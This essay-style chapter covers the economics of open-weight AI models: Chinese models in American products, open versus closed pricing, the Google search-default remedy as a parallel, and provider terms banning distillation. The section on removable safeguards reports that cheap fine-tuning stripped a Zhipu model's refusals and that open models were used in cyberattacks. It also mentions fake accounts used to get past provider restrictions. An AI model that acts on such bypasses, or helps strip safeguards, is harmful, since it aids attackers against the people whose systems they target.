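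Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its 2025 model Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Even a large company can meet this condition without anyone's agreement. A research-only licence, such as the one the French company Mistral chose for its Large 2 model in 2024, is far more restrictive because every business has to negotiate before it can sell a product that uses the model.

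According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences for the strongest Chinese models also require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. If this requirement depends on a company's current size, a delivery firm could build on a model for two years, grow past the threshold and have to bargain when switching models would be most expensive. The firm might still be able to keep using an older version released under an older licence.

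### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The committee and the House Select Committee on China published their findings on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of three American companies that build on Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

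Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap".

Airbnb probably saves much more by automating support than by using an open model instead of a closed one. Suppose each exchange uses 5,000 tokens, for a total of 400 million a day. At the average prices that Nagle and Yue found in 2025, an open model would cost $92 a day and a closed one $744, a difference of about $238,000 a year. If one exchange in ten replaces a $5 phone call, automation would save $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million a year.

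Airbnb's results are consistent with this. Analysts at Raymond James estimate that AI resolved about 40% of the company's support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Support costs per booking fell by 17% in a year, and the analysts credit AI for most of the drop. They don't separate Qwen's effect from that of Airbnb's other AI tools.

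Guests may get faster answers, but Airbnb gets the money first, and guests will share in it only if competition pushes down booking fees. Alibaba gets no licence fee, though it may gain reputation and future customers. A free model can therefore be open to every company while the profit from building on it stays with those that already have customers.

DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that it could switch most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. An open licence protects a company from a developer that raises prices, but it does not make the model easy to remove. Engineers have written instructions to suit how the model behaves and tested other software against its answers, and they would have to redo that work for any replacement, open or closed.

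The third company, Anysphere, makes the Cursor coding tool. It built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers bought Composer 2 under Cursor's name and learned about the base model only after an independent developer identified it. Anysphere had added its own training, so it deserved some of what customers paid, but they could not tell how much of the product was new.

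### The committees' case against Chinese models

The two Republican chairmen want American companies to use fewer Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, by the committees' figures, Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison.

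The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and equipment from another Chinese company, ZTE. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models much faster than a carrier could replace the equipment on its towers. But a carrier knows which towers have Huawei radios, whereas companies can rename and adapt a model until their customers don't know where it came from.

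Running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk that user data will go to China, as the committees acknowledge, but it doesn't fix flaws in the model itself. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Testing might catch this, but only if the tests include such topics.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's twelve recommendations. They include an American open-weight programme, a list of the models inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. The companies did not immediately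 respond to Smalley's request for comment. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

The list of models seems the most useful of these ideas, because it would help buyers whatever they think of China. A ban would mean more if American models were as good as Chinese ones, and the gap between them has narrowed since the report came out. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model.

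### How much use open models could get

Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much money users lose by not using open models. They collected daily use and price data from OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and matched each model with its scores on standard tests. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for model access through APIs, the interfaces that let a program use another company's model.

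Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and brought in about 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, while open models cost $0.23, or 87% less. Yet open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue still found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones, though the result was not statistically significant in some versions of the calculation.

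In some cases the cheaper model was also better. Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming problems (52% to 46%). It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, so a company using a billion tokens a month would have paid $180 instead of $2,000. GPT-4.1 still got far more use.

Nagle and Yue then simulated replacing closed models with open ones. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and better on a given test, and moved all the closed model's use to it. The median saving was 70.6% of the platform's revenue. Applying that rate to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, they calculated a saving of $24.8 billion a year. With other matching rules and market estimates, the saving ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

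The market estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. It is based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimated spending in the first half of 2025 at $8.6 billion. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth to get $35.1 billion for the year, which requires spending in the second half to be about three times as high as in the first. If spending had been the same in both halves, the saving would have been about $12.1 billion.

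The simulation also assumes that a tiny part of the market represents the whole. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate cautious, because people who choose a platform for comparing models are probably more open to cheap ones than other buyers. But Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that the $24.8 billion leaves out the cost of switching. DoorDash's six months of work, for example, would not be counted. Some users could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

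Whatever its true size, the saving would mostly be a transfer. Users would keep billions of dollars that closed developers now receive, and the developers would have less to spend on new models. That may still be a good exchange for the public, but the economy would not grow by $24.8 billion. The paper estimates that open models already save their users much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This smaller estimate is relevant because Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open software.

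### Use and capability in late 2026

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, about 29 times as many as in the same week of 2025. Six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of those tokens, or 53%. If all six are open-weight, as nearly all the Chinese models in the August rankings were, the closed models' share has fallen from 80% to less than half.

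Spending has shifted less. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending on software implementation, the type of task on which OpenRouter's customers spend the most. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. That is still a notable change from 2025, when all open models together accounted for about 4% of the platform's revenue.

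OpenRouter's rankings leave out developers' own services and the models that companies run for themselves, so they are a poor guide to the whole market. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reported that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter's November total works out to 30 trillion a day. Neither figure would include Airbnb's Qwen models, which run on servers that Airbnb rents itself.

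Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model on a given day and counts the days since a public closed model first scored as high. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index designed for comparisons over time. The best closed model had 368, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

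Each of these gaps grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, so the gap with the laboratories' private models is probably longer.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend line for one index and projected that downloadable models would catch up with the frontier on that date. Dborin offered the date partly as a joke, since the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Nagle and Yue had found that the time to catch up on science questions fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. A lag of three to six months has been fairly typical since, with no clear sign that it is about to disappear.

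### Why buyers pass over cheap models

A few months' lag matters a lot for some work. A law firm that sends an AI agent through thousands of documents may lose more from one missed clause than it saves on tokens. Mozilla reports a test in which a model must find several facts scattered through a million-token text. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded 41% of the time. An average score across many tests can hide a difference like that.

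For everyday work, the obstacles to using open models are often practical. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products less often, by 12 percentage points. When asked about difficulties with open models, 27% named infrastructure costs, 26% security or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Closed services usually come with security certificates that a hospital or bank would otherwise have to arrange itself.

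Nagle and Yue also list less rational reasons, though they could not measure how much each one matters. Some managers believe that using an open model makes their data public, or that a Chinese model on a server in Ohio can send information to the Chinese government. Others don't notice when a better model appears. And if something goes wrong, a manager who picked an unfamiliar model to save $1,800 a month lacks the excuse of having bought from a famous company.

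Published weights give every company the right to switch models, but the model already in its software remains the default until somebody spends time replacing it. The same inertia keeps workers in the pension fund their employer chose. Hosts reduce the effort of switching by offering open models through a ready-made interface. Platforms such as OpenRouter reduce it further and charge a fee, which was 5.5% on purchased credit in 2025. Stripe, a payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, so some of the gain from free weights may go to Stripe.

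### Who pays for the next model

Competition among hosts keeps prices low, which makes the cost of training hard to recover. Suppose a model costs $200 million to train and $0.20 per million tokens to run. If rival hosts hold the price at $0.23, the developer earns three cents per million tokens and must sell about 6,700 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. DeepSeek's most popular model handled 65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. At that rate, recovering the cost would take nearly two years, and better models would have replaced it well before then.

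A closed model that sold for $1.86 would recover the same $200 million after about 120 trillion tokens. Customers would buy fewer tokens at that price, so the comparison overstates the closed developer's advantage, but it shows why most companies that publish weights need another source of income. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba and Amazon rent out cloud computers.

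Meta had a similar reason. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended publishing Llama by saying that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models. A free model also kept Meta from depending on a rival's. A year later, with far more money going into training, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and Meta has since turned to closed models for its most capable systems. Everyone who had downloaded Llama could keep it, but companies that had counted on regular improvements had to look elsewhere, and many turned to Chinese developers.

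In a 2025 economics paper on open-sourcing GPTs, Mahyar Habibi treats the decision to publish a model as a trade-off between immediate revenue and faster technical progress. Outsiders improve a published model, and the developer can use their improvements in its own products. Medium-sized firms have the most reason to publish, because a developer with very few products gains little from those improvements and one that dominates the market can make most of them itself. Habibi also finds in the data that firms are less likely to release a model the further it is ahead of its rivals. If that pattern holds, a developer that publishes to catch up may stop once it has succeeded.

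There are early signs of this in China. The House Homeland Security Committee says the leading developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It also reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price.

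Customers who dislike a price rise like DeepSeek's can take the same weights to another host, which they could not do if the model were closed. Publication does not protect them if DeepSeek keeps its next model closed. They can still run the old one, but they will fall further behind the longer they rely on it. The default is therefore irrevocable only for models already published, and companies and governments can stop the release of new ones at any time.

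### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as writing working malware. A company that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse, block accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. When the weights are public, anybody can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. The House report describes this happening to a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that had refused about 95% of harmful requests. Bot Mutiny reports that the further training cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%.

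Licences don't help much here. A ban on criminal use may influence a company like Airbnb, which has lawyers, but the risk of infringing copyright will not deter someone who is already planning to rob a bank.

The same Zhipu model shows why removable safeguards matter more than they did a few years ago. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with free models, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also called the model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model with an open-source hacking tool to break into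 several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October.

It is hard to say how much of this harm came from publishing the weights. Criminals can also trick closed models or use stolen accounts, and security teams use open models to find flaws in their own systems. The relevant measure is the harm beyond what attackers could have done without the published weights. Neither the South Korean case nor the $4,400 figure measures that, although the $4,400 figure does show that safeguards inside published weights will not stop anyone with a modest budget.

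The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cybersecurity index, matches the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For example, a closed model might find a flaw in hospital software in January, and the manufacturer might issue a repair in March. If an open model that can find the same flaw arrives in August, a hospital that installed the repair in April is safe, but one that waits until October is exposed for two months. The lag protects only organisations that install repairs before it ends, and small hospitals and local governments often take longer.

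Like these dangers, some benefits of publishing a model depend on the release being irreversible. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a researcher can examine a model without permission from the company that made it. A business in a poor country can build on a model without fearing that a foreign supplier will cut it off. These benefits are large for a model that summarises support calls, and most models pose no unusual danger. The case for publishing is much weaker for a model that can carry out an attack by itself.

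Delaying publication is a reasonable compromise for the strongest models. A developer could sell access for six months, watch how people misuse the model, give software makers time to fix the flaws it finds in their products, and then decide whether to publish. Users would wait longer for the free version and might never get it. But waiting keeps the choice open, because a developer can't take back a model after publishing it.

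## The free Web and the paid-for search default

In 1993 two publicly funded institutions made opposite decisions about the rival systems they had developed for finding information on the internet. In February the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for some uses of its server software for Gopher, which arranged documents in menus. On 30 April CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gave up all its rights in the basic software of the World Wide Web, which connects pages by links. CERN could not take this release back, just as a developer cannot take back an open-weight model.

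### Gopher's fees and CERN's release

Gopher was a success at the time. Hundreds of servers had appeared since its release in April 1991, and its annual conference drew the World Bank and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2016). The fees applied only to the university's own server program, and anyone could write another. But a company that used another program couldn't be sure the university wouldn't ask it for money later.

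Accounts differ on whether the university ever charged for Gopher. CJR's *"WorldWideWeb" software enters the public domain* (2013) reports that the university started charging that spring. According to the blog history *The Internet Almost Became a Menu*, educational institutions stayed exempt and the fee schedule never took effect. Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's developers, thought the announcement alone had "socially killed Gopher".

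CERN released a simple browser, a basic server and a library of shared code into the public domain, letting anyone use, copy, change and distribute them. But material in the public domain has no owner who can stop a company from turning it into a closed product, as CERN's *Licensing the Web* explains. From November 1994, CERN therefore kept the copyright in new versions while still giving everyone a free and irrevocable right to use them.

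By late 1993 there were more than 500 known web servers, and the Web carried 1% of internet traffic, according to CERN. Gopher stopped growing. The timing fits the theory that the licences decided the contest, but Mosaic, a browser from the University of Illinois that showed pictures on the page, came out in the same year. People who had seen both systems might have preferred the Web regardless of price. It is hard to separate the effect of the licences from that of Mosaic because there is no group of similar systems for comparison, as there was for the Bell patents.

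The licence probably mattered most to people who were deciding what to build on. They might spend years working on a system only for its owner to change the terms, as the university that owned Gopher had just done. The history of the transistor also suggests that newcomers care more about knowing the terms than about paying nothing. But a free licence was not enough by itself. Hardly anybody returned to Gopher after the university released it under one in September 2000.

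### How the gains moved to the entrance

CERN's release spread the gains from building on the Web very widely. A bakery can publish a website without asking permission or paying for the underlying technology. But its customers still have to find the site, and the release did not determine who would help them. Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* recalls that some people already feared in 1993 that Mosaic's makers would try to monopolise the Web as a commercial product.

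The search engine became the most valuable entrance to the Web. Google first won its position by being better, as even its critics accept. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, credits it with a clean interface and excellent results when it had many rivals. Google now handles about 90% of the world's web searches.

Google also pays to be the preset search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. It paid these companies more than $26 billion in 2021, and it paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Most of the money is a share of advertising revenue. Suppose the bakery pays Google $3 when somebody searches for a birthday cake and clicks on its ad. If the phone maker's share is a third, it gets $1 and Google keeps $2. The bakery and its customer both use the Web itself for free, but the $3 goes to the two companies that control access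 to it.

The payments also discourage the companies best placed to compete. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that he couldn't disagree that the money gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

### The monopoly ruling and the remedy

The US government sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Its exclusive contracts had kept rivals from getting the queries and clicks they needed to improve their search engines.

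A year later, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set the remedy. The judge banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and to sell them search results while they develop their own. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also refused to ban payments for preset placement, although he agreed that a ban could in theory open the market.

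The judge first considered the choice distributors would face as soon as a ban began. Apple could keep Google as the default because its customers prefer it, and Google would then get the same searches for free and save billions. Or Apple could take a smaller payment from a weaker search engine. The judge thought the lost income could hurt phone makers and might put Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, out of business. He also hoped that well-funded AI companies would now compete with Google for placement, and said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

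The US District Court for the District of Columbia limited default contracts to one year in its *Final Judgment* (2025), issued in December. Rivals can therefore bid every year, but so can Google, which has far more advertising revenue to share. For this reason, Sharma (2025) argues in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* that the remedy will not open the market.

Both sides have appealed. Google maintains that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The government argues that the judge never determined whether restoring competition required a payment ban, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according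 to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The remedy took effect in February 2026, but the data sharing had not begun by May because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify (MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026)). In October Google was still objecting to the enforcers' plans for carrying it out.

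### What people did when the default changed

If people use Google because they prefer it, as Google argues, they should go back to it after somebody changes their search engine. Many should stay with the new one if, as the government argues, they use Google because it was there first. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* on Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a computer. In spring 2024 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 kept it to the end. About 96% were Google users, whom the researchers divided at random into groups.

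One group of 149 people had to actively choose a default search engine, and the researchers showed them how to set it. This is roughly what a choice screen does when it asks people to pick from a list. The exercise removed the effort of finding the setting and made everyone think about the question. Bing's share of the group's searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, compared with 1% in a control group that learned only how to change bookmarks.

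The researchers offered another 136 people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back. Bing's share across the whole group, including those who refused, was 73% during the two days, 50% after a week and 44% after two weeks, and then settled at about 40%.

A third set of people were offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same active choice as the first group. While the payments lasted, Bing's share of searches was 31% among those offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. So a dollar was enough to get many people to switch, but about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. In the last week of the study, well after the payments had ended, Bing still had 22% of searches across these groups.

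People in the third group made the same free choice as those in the first, with the same help, but they had used Bing for two weeks and were far more likely to pick it. When asked why, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Many Google users would choose Google if asked, but they had formed that preference without trying the alternative.

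Forgetfulness explains much of the rest. Bing's final share of searches was 40% in the group that got no reminder and 22% in the group that had to choose again. The gap is a rough measure of inertia, because more people accepted the two-day offer and they had less time to learn about Bing. Survey answers also suggest that inertia mattered. Among people who had stayed with Bing after the two-day switch, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep Bing.

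Existing Bing users behaved differently. Asking them to choose raised Google's share of their searches from 3.8% to 18%. Among those first paid to try Google, the share ended at 16%, which was not significantly different. They seem to have already known what Google was like. A choice screen on every device could therefore help Google.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate several policies for desktop computers, where they put Bing's starting share at 11%. Choice screens in Chrome would add 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave users worse off by $73 a year on average, because many inattentive people would be stuck with a search engine they like less. The researchers' most interesting proposal, to start everybody on Bing and show a choice screen later, would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about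 as well off as before.

These simulations depend on a model of how people choose, and the experiment did not test a delayed choice screen directly. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and none of the results come from phones, where changing a setting may be harder. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, one had been a litigation consultant for Google, and Microsoft supplied data on Bing.

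An earlier version of the study also predicted a large loss to users if Bing became the default everywhere, and Judge Mehta cited this as a reason for caution about a payment ban. The prediction supports caution about replacing one universal default with another. It is much less relevant to policies that let people try a rival and then ask them to choose, which left users almost no worse off in the simulation.

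### Whether the payments make phones cheaper

Phone companies also defended the payments to the court, saying that some of the money reaches customers. A Samsung executive testified that without it the company might have to raise prices or remove features. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon said that such payments help fund their discounts on phones.

The argument makes economic sense. Suppose a phone costs $300 to make and will bring its maker $20 in search revenue. The maker can sell it for $290 and still come out $10 ahead, and competition from other makers will push it towards doing so. A company with less competition can keep more of the $20. The payment Apple received in 2022 came to roughly $90 for each iPhone sold that year. Cue told the court that losing the money would mean fewer new products and features, but he did not say that Apple would charge more.

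The judge found that Google's contracts let it earn monopoly profits on text advertisements. If the bakery pays more for its advertisement than it would in a competitive market, it will try to recover the cost from people who buy cakes. In that case, phone owners pay for some of their own $20 discount when they shop elsewhere. Nobody at the trial established how much the payments lower phone prices or how much the advertising costs raise other prices, and the witnesses who predicted higher phone prices worked for companies that receive the payments.

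The defence is a fairly strong argument against a sudden ban. Economists for both sides agreed that rivals would at first pay distributors less than Google does, and the judge called the risk of harm "far from small". It is a weaker argument for exclusive contracts, because Google can pay a phone maker without forbidding it to offer anything else. The judge also mentioned a compromise that would let Google pay companies to distribute its search engine but not to make it the default. He had too little evidence about its effects to order it.

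### Choice screens in Europe

The European Union relies more on asking users to choose. After the European Commission fined Google over Android in 2018, Google began showing new Android users in Europe a list of search engines. At first it auctioned places on the list, so small rivals had to pay Google to appear, but it dropped the charge in 2021.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, goes further by requiring the largest platforms to let people choose a search engine and a browser at first use. Research that Allcott and colleagues cite found that the Android choice screen had only a small effect on market shares. This fits the results from their own active-choice group, since people shown a list tend to pick the name they know. Judge Mehta refused to order choice screens in the United States, partly because nobody had shown that they increase competition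 between search engines.

The European law also mentions virtual assistants, but the duty applies only to services the Commission has designated, and its first list, in September 2023, included no assistants.

### Assistants that come with the device

AI assistants now come built into devices and software, as search engines do. Google puts Gemini on Android phones and in Chrome, and Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows, Edge and its office programs. In January 2025 Google began paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini. This can spread the benefits of AI quickly, because people who have never looked for an AI tool find one on a new phone. The company that controls the phone can also charge for the placement, as it does with search.

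The American remedy covers assistants because the judge wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over to AI. If a phone maker wants to put ChatGPT behind the side button, Google may not withhold its app store or its search payments in response. Google may still pay to put Gemini there, for a year at a time, but not on the condition that the phone maker leaves out rival assistants. These rules apply to devices sold in the United States. They don't stop Google from presetting Gemini on its own phones, and they don't bind Microsoft or Apple.

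The judgment has a separate clause on Apple's products, including the Safari browser and the assistant Siri. Google may not make its payment for placement in one product conditional on placement in another, and it must leave Apple free to promote other AI products. In January 2026 the two companies announced a different kind of deal, under which Google's Gemini models would help run a new version of Siri. According to press reports, Apple's payment is about $1 billion a year. If that is right, Google pays Apple many times more for access to iPhone users' searches than Apple pays Google for the AI behind Siri. Users would still see only Siri, and Apple could later change the model without asking them.

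There is little good evidence on how much preset placement changes which assistant people use. No public experiment seems to have tested this for assistants as Allcott and colleagues did for search. ChatGPT built its audience as a website and an app that people had to seek out, while Copilot came with Windows and still had far fewer users in 2025. Placement alone is clearly not enough to win, at least against a rival people already know. Gemini's use grew quickly in the same year, but Google had also improved the model and released a popular image generator, so it is unclear how much the preset position contributed.

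The search experiment suggests that a default assistant is most likely to affect people who have never used another one. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years resembles the Bing users who already knew Google, and will probably go back to ChatGPT on a new phone. But people whose first assistant is the one behind the side button have nothing to compare it with, and may never find out that another would suit them better. This group will include many of the people a default is supposed to help most.

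Defaults in office software may be even harder to leave. An employer usually picks one assistant for everyone, and an employee who prefers another may need permission to install it. Allcott and colleagues think few of their participants used computers managed by an employer, so their results may understate how hard such defaults are to leave.

A preset assistant can also have abilities that a downloaded one lacks. If only the phone maker's chosen assistant can read the calendar, send messages and set alarms, anyone who switches to a rival loses those functions. A choice screen would not help much, because the options would not be equally useful. The owner of a popular app can create the same problem inside the app, as Meta's rules for rival chatbots on WhatsApp show.

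## Terms that decide who may use a model and for what

Anyone who uses a closed model, whether through a phone's assistant or an API, accepts terms that the model's developer wrote alone. AT&T's customers were in a similar position until regulators let them attach their own devices. Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that while others debate how to govern AI, providers can settle the same questions in their terms of service, which they can rewrite at any time. The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore the default for almost everyone who builds on their models, and only a customer with some bargaining power is likely to get different ones.

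### Bans on building a competitor

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let customers keep what the models write but limit what customers may do with it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may not use the service to build a competing product, train a competing model or resell access without approval. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) ban developing models that compete with Google's own. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement barred business customers from training competing models on OpenAI's outputs, and the company's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply a similar ban to individuals.

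The 2025 agreement made an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer kept them in-house. For example, a travel agency could have OpenAI's model label 50,000 emails as bookings, complaints or refunds, then train a small model on those labels and run it in its own office. If the agency sells the small model to other agencies, it loses the exception and may break the agreement if OpenAI regards the email sorter as a competitor.

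Anthropic's ban is broader because it covers competing products as well as models. Anthropic sells its own coding tool, so a startup that builds a coding assistant on Claude, Anthropic's model, can be both its customer and its competitor. In June 2025 the coding startup Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Press reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

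These bans mainly target distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A developer might send a strong model 100,000 maths problems, keep the worked solutions and train a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model gains some of the strong model's skill at a fraction of what the strong model cost to develop. AI companies routinely distil their own models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account need not look suspicious. Collecting this many answers is also cheap. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, according to *Demystifying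 the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), so 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $400,000.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe shared premium subscriptions and "transfer stations", grey-market go-betweens that help users get around geographic restrictions. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call it the core of these companies' strategy.

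In September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral practice, said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. In July, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distil American models at all, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The September reply is reasonable about the technique but does not address the alleged fake accounts, which seem the strongest part of the American case.

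American companies also disagree. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, while Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July defending distillation as an essential technique. The signers wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, so it benefits from having many developers.

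It is unclear whether a court would enforce the bans. US copyright law protects human authors, so text a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright for the provider to license. The provider would have to rely on its contract. Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage* explains that federal copyright law overrides state laws that overlap with it too much, and that recent appeals court decisions suggest this rule could defeat some limits on outputs. *Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 law essay, urges courts to hesitate before enforcing contracts that give one company exclusive control over learning that copyright deliberately leaves free.

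*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, by legallayer, points out that American courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering, even though engineers may normally take apart a product they have bought. On this view, a company that accepts a ban on distillation and knowingly breaks it cannot use that freedom as a defense. In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant expects the legal fight to be about access. A provider would have a fairly weak claim against a customer who signed up honestly and a stronger one against somebody who used fake accounts.

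A provider can close an account without going to court. Anthropic, for example, may suspend any customer it "reasonably believes" has broken the ban. The bans restrain honest small companies the most, because a suspension would immediately stop a ten-person startup's only product from working, while a group with thousands of fake accounts would lose little.

Stricter enforcement would also affect people who never agreed to the terms. If the agencies are right about Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, some of the cheap open-weight models that American companies run got part of their ability from closed American models. Without distillation, open models would probably fall further behind. But developers have less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model if rivals can copy much of its skill for a small fraction of that.

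### Countries, owners and purposes

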